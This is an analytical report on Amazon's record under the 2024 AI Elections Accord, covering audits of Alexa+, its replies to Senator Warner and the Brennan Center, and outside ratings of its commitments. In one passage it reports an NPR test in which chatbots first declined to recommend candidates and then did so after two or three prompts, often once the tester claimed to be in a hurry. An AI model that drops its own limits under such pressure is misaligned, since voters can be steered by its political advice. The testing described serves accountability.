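Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, reported an early audit of Alexa+ and two other voice assistants by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The testers used 20 false claims, five of them about US politics. For each claim, they asked each assistant whether it was true, asked for details as if it were true, and requested a script that presented it as fact. Alexa+ repeated none of the claims in 60 attempts. Gemini Live repeated false claims 14 times and ChatGPT Voice 13 times.

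Amazon credited its guardrails and its partnerships with news organisations, including the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 local newspapers. Alexa+ did markedly better than the earlier assistant, which had quoted Rumble, but only 15 of the prompts concerned US politics, and refusals counted as successes. The audit shows that Alexa+ resisted known falsehoods, but not whether it could give a voter the right registration deadline.

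Researchers did put such questions to other systems. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* covered ChatGPT and Google AI, and reported error rates of 8.2% and 6.9% in a preliminary round and zero in the main one, although many answers were incomplete. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR, the US public radio network, that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

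In a study of seven AI services that NPR drew on, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In NPR's own test, five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates, but four produced lists after two or three prompts, often once the tester claimed to be in a hurry. Neither test included Alexa+, and there appears to be no published test of how it answered voters' questions before the midterms.

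Claude's results in the study that NPR used may have some bearing on Alexa+. In 2024 Reuters reported that Amazon planned to run the new Alexa mainly on Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as AllSides noted at the time. In the study, Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one in three voting questions. Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through a software interface where some safeguards may have been inactive. The researchers said they had compared this interface with the web version and found similar results. Claude's error rate is not a reliable estimate for Alexa+, because Amazon uses several models and adds its own news sources and guardrails.

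## What did Amazon report, and how did outsiders rate it?

Amazon answered questions about its work under the accord from Senator Warner in 2024 and the Brennan Center in January 2025, but posted nothing on the accord's own progress page. Based on these answers, the Brennan Center concluded that Amazon had met five of the eight commitments, partly met one and left two unmet.

### The reply to Senator Warner

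Warner's letter of 14 May 2024 contained nine questions and gave companies ten days to answer, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024). He asked about provenance marks and licence terms, and also how the companies were educating voters, what they offered to news organisations, and how they worked with candidates and election officials. He also asked how victims of impersonation could report a fake, and whether platforms would contribute to a common database of content that broke their rules.

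Warner published the replies on 7 August. *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024) lists 20 companies that answered, including Amazon, and four that did not: Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota.

Amazon told Warner that it watermarked Titan's pictures "to help reduce the spread of disinformation", according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. According to the Brennan Center's summary of the letter, Amazon also said that AWS's terms forbid removing the watermark, that its checking tool works only on Titan pictures, and that it was working to adopt the C2PA standard. The ban on removal binds only AWS customers, so it doesn't cover other people who copy a picture from social media.

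Amazon wrote that all its services use machine learning to detect content that breaks their rules, that trust and safety teams review what the software flags, and that users can also report content. It cited policies against misinformation and deceptive uses of AI for its store, Twitch, AWS and Alexa, and said it removes or disables content that violates them. The AWS policy forbids customers from using its AI tools to "depict a person's voice or likeness without their consent". This rule covers a faked speech by a candidate but not a fake notice giving the wrong polling date, which Amazon would have to handle under its general misinformation rules.

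Amazon mainly cited memberships as evidence of cooperation. It named the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body for developers of advanced AI), the Partnership on AI (which brings companies and civil society groups together), and a consortium at the US standards agency NIST. It also mentioned a G7-linked project on building trust in the age of generative AI. The evaluators found nothing in the letter on transparency to the public or on public awareness, although Warner had asked directly about public education.

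Warner thanked the companies for their "thoughtful engagement" but saw "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in how they enforced their policies. He was also disappointed that few gave users a clear way to report impersonation. He did not single out Amazon, but the Brennan Center's summary of Amazon's letter has the kind of gap he described. It mentions policies and review teams but includes no figures for staff or fakes removed.

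### The missing progress entry

In September 2024 the AI Elections Accord website published *Progress by company*, which has short updates from 13 signatories but none from Amazon. The 13 are Adobe, Anthropic, GitHub, Google, LG AI Research, LinkedIn, McAfee, Meta, Microsoft, Nota, OpenAI, TikTok and Truepic.

The entries vary in substance. Microsoft reported more than 150 training sessions for political groups in 23 countries, with over 4,700 participants. LG AI Research described an assistant for LG group employees, which has little to do with elections. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, noted that it is neither a general social platform nor a generator of AI media, but it still described a new policy against tools built for disinformation. So a company that doubted whether the accord covered its products could still explain what it had done.

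Amazon had news to report that month: it had just joined C2PA's steering committee and begun adding Content Credentials to images generated by Titan. The Brennan Center could not determine when the organisers asked for updates, so the request may have come too early for Amazon to include these steps. Amazon has not publicly explained its absence.

### A reply that left out elections

On 18 December 2024 the Brennan Center asked Amazon's press office what the company had done under the accord and the White House commitments of July 2023. It set a deadline of 16 January and suggested that Amazon address the numbered commitments one by one. A week after the deadline, an Amazon communications manager blamed "multiple unexpected absences" for the delay. Schrantz (2025) of Amazon replied by email on 28 January.

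Schrantz's email does not mention elections or name the accord. It first covers the security of Amazon's Nova models and Bedrock, including encryption, private network connections and a certificate for managing AI risks. It then describes safety testing, rewards for outside research, industry memberships, and the watermarks in Nova Canvas and Nova Reel. It does not mention Titan, Twitch or Alexa.

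The double request may partly explain this. Schrantz referred to "voluntary commitments around the responsible development of AI", which fits the White House commitments better than the accord. But Google received the same request and answered the two parts separately, referring the Brennan Center to its progress entry for the accord and then listing its work under the White House commitments, where it also mentioned testing how its Gemini model handled election questions. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, replied within hours and pointed to an update on its election preparations.

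### The Brennan Center's ratings

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated each company on each commitment in all three reports. The composite score is the best of the three ratings. Amazon's were as follows:

| Commitment | Reply to Warner, 2024 | Progress page, September 2024 | Email, January 2025 | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology to reduce risk | Partly met | Not met | Met | Met |
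| 2. Assessing models | Partly met | Not met | Met | Met |
| 3. Detecting fakes on platforms | Met | Not met | Not met | Met |
| 4. Responding to fakes | Met | Not met | Not met | Met |
| 5. Cooperation across the industry | Partly met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met |
| 6. Transparency to the public | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| 7. Engagement with civil society and experts | Met | Not met | Partly met | Met |
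| 8. Public awareness | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The evaluators accepted the companies' accounts without checking them, so "Met" means that Amazon described relevant work in enough detail, not that the work succeeded. Amazon received a "Met" on commitment 3 by citing its moderation systems and a checking tool that recognises only Amazon's own pictures. The evaluators did not test whether Twitch would catch a fake video of a candidate.

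A "not met" rating can mean only that a company reported nothing. Amazon received eight such ratings for the progress page because it submitted nothing, though its products were the same as before. These ratings did not lower its composite result, which keeps only the best rating for each commitment. On the Warner letter alone, Amazon would have three commitments met, three partly met and two not met. On the January email alone, it would have two met, two partly met and four not met.

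The rating on commitment 6 understates what Amazon published. The Brennan Center's criteria for transparency include model cards, and Amazon's service cards for Titan Image Generator and Nova are of this kind. Amazon also described its testing and watermarks in a public update in July 2024, which the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2024) covered. But the evaluators counted only what a company included in its replies, and they recorded nothing from Amazon for this commitment. The rating is still reasonable for elections, since voters can't learn from a card about an image model how Twitch or Amazon's store handles a fake.

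Amazon's rating on commitment 7 looks generous. It got full credit in the Warner column for its part in the G7-linked project, but on commitment 5 the evaluators gave it only partial credit because it listed memberships without saying what it had done in them. They also marked down Anthropic and the chip designer Arm on commitment 7 for giving too little detail about their outside work. By that standard, Amazon would probably have earned "partly met" for its single project as well.

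### Two ratings that rose after the vote

The ratings for commitments 1 and 2 rose from "partly met" to "met" because of the January email. Its evidence concerned the Nova models, which Amazon launched four weeks after the US election. The launch fell within the accord's term, but before the vote nobody could have used Nova Canvas to make a fake or its watermark to identify one.

For commitment 1, Amazon could have cited better evidence, the Content Credentials it added to Titan in September. In Amazon's email, Schrantz mentioned the metadata only for Nova Canvas, a later product. The higher rating is still defensible because Amazon did improve its marking before the election.

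The higher rating on commitment 2 is harder to justify. The evaluators had rated Amazon's first answer "partly met" because it did not show that Amazon had assessed each service for its capacity to make or spread deceptive AI election content. The January email did not show this either. The dangers it named were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and the capacity of models to deceive. Testing for these dangers may be valuable, but it does not measure how easily someone could fake a candidate's picture.

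Amazon's public documents contain somewhat better evidence. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that Amazon's technical report on Nova described testing for political misinformation. This testing is closer to the subject of commitment 2, but it again concerns Nova. Amazon's July 2024 update described repeated human testing of Titan for safety, security, privacy, accuracy and fairness, but SiliconANGLE's account of the update mentions no specific election test.

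### Amazon beside other signatories

Amazon received more "met" ratings than either Adobe or Anthropic, but also more "not met" ratings. Adobe and Anthropic each met four commitments, partly met three and failed to meet one. Adobe did well on provenance and public education, but failed on assessing models because it reported no assessments. Anthropic, whose main product, Claude, writes text, got partial credit for technology that reduces risk.

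Anthropic and Amazon were both rated "met" on commitment 2, but on very different evidence. Anthropic described testing for misuse before elections in India, South Africa, Mexico, France, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It also published its method and a set of results in June 2024, which earned it a "met" on transparency. Amazon described general safety tests on models it released after the US vote. The composite scores for commitment 2 don't show this difference, so readers would have to go back to the companies' replies to find it.

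Amazon's response record was about average. According to the Brennan Center, 85% of the signatories gave Warner some information, but fewer than half posted a progress entry and only 12 of 27 answered the center's own request. Six did all three: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Companies that replied to Warner covered 75% of the commitments on average, the same share as Amazon, which covered six of eight.

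The Brennan Center praised Google's letter to Warner for its detail. Google described its election information panels and a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. An outsider could ask the fund whether it received the money. Amazon said its services have detection software and review teams, but gave outsiders no comparable way to check this.

### How Amazon scored on its White House promises

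Wang and colleagues studied the eight White House commitments of 2023, the other set in the Brennan Center's request. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

Amazon scored 66.7%, level with Meta and above the average of 53.3%. OpenAI led with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. On the individual commitments, Amazon scored 100% for provenance and 86% for public reporting, but only 33% for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. The researchers found evidence that Amazon's staff ran such tests, but none that outsiders did.

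Amazon's perfect score on provenance is less impressive than it looks, because 14 of the 16 companies got 100%. Anthropic got it by default because it made no image, video or audio models. Amazon received the point for marking audio because Nova did not produce audio, and the point for detection tools partly because it had said an update for Nova was coming. The researchers asked whether companies had detection tools but did not ask how accurate the tools were.

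This study and the Brennan Center seem to conflict on public reporting, where the study gave Amazon 86% and the Brennan Center rated it "not met". The difference comes mostly from method. Wang and colleagues searched for Amazon's documents and gave it credit for reporting Nova's capabilities, limits and intended uses, while the Brennan Center relied on Amazon to mention such work in its replies. They also assessed different commitments. The White House commitment covered AI models in general, and the accord's covered deceptive election content. Amazon could therefore have been fairly open about its models while telling the public little about deceptive election content.

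The two studies agree more closely on public awareness. Amazon got credit for its free AI courses, part of a plan to train two million people by 2025. No company, including Amazon, got credit for helping citizens understand the technology.

Neither study tested Amazon's products. Wang and colleagues scored each company mainly on its leading model at the end of 2024, which for Amazon was again Nova, so their results are also of little use for judging Titan during the election. Before the vote, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, called Amazon's watermarks and model cards "useful and appreciated" in *Assessing Amazon's Call for 'Global Responsible AI Policies'* (2024), though it had reservations about the company's wider policy proposals.

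### No audits and no common measures

The Brennan Center objected mainly that companies could "claim the public goodwill" of signing without having to account for what they did next. The accord required no reports, set no agreed measures and gave outsiders no way to audit a company's claims. Civil society groups could have helped with all three, but the companies had not included them as participants.

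Amazon's replies show why common measures matter. With a standard form, Amazon might have had to state how many election fakes it found on Twitch, how quickly it removed them, and what share of edited Titan pictures its detector recognised. Instead, it could choose its own evidence, and in January 2025 it cited encryption and network security. The Brennan Center proposed that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, with a board of outside experts overseeing the auditors. Common funding would make it harder for a company to pick a lenient auditor.

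There is still a reasonable case for voluntary reporting. The Brennan Center said the more substantial replies provided some accountability where many governments had required none. Wang and colleagues wrote that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk. The accord also gave Warner specific promises to ask about, and without his questions the public would know less about Amazon's policies.

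This benefit depends on someone continuing to ask, and on companies replying with more than their existing marketing. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they did for each commitment, so the public could tell whether they had changed anything because of their promise. It would have been useful to ask Amazon this, because its watermark was older than the accord.

### New requests in 2026

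Warner wrote to technology companies again on 16 March 2026, before the midterm elections. He asked for visible and hidden watermarks, detection tools for companies to share with trusted news organisations, and fast channels for checking suspect media. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026) lists 17 recipients, and Amazon is not one of them.

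His office did not explain the choice. He also wrote to Midjourney, Canva and Reddit, which never joined the accord. Amazon still offered Nova Canvas at the time and ran Twitch, so both halves of the letter, one for makers of AI tools and one for platforms, could have applied to it.

Members of the House of Representatives also did not include Amazon when they wrote to AI companies on 13 May about the accuracy of AI answers on candidates and voting. Their letter, which concerned the most widely used language models, went to the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Perplexity and xAI (Office of Representative Lawler, 2026). Amazon's Alexa+ had been open to everyone in the United States for three months by then.

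On 17 June, 24 civil society groups, including the NAACP and Common Cause, asked each company to commit or recommit to the accord for future elections and to publish what it did. They made the request in Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), an open letter to "Tech Company Executives" that names no specific recipient. The groups called the 2024 commitments "an important starting place" but acknowledged that companies had carried them out unevenly.

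Verified Voting and the other groups also asked for reports before and after the November vote, with figures on the election problems each company found, how it found them, which rules they broke and what it did about them. Companies had not agreed on any such figures in 2024. The groups also wanted chatbots to direct people who ask when, where or how to vote to official election websites instead of generating an answer. That rule would also suit Alexa+. Amazon does not appear to have answered the letter publicly or renewed its pledge.
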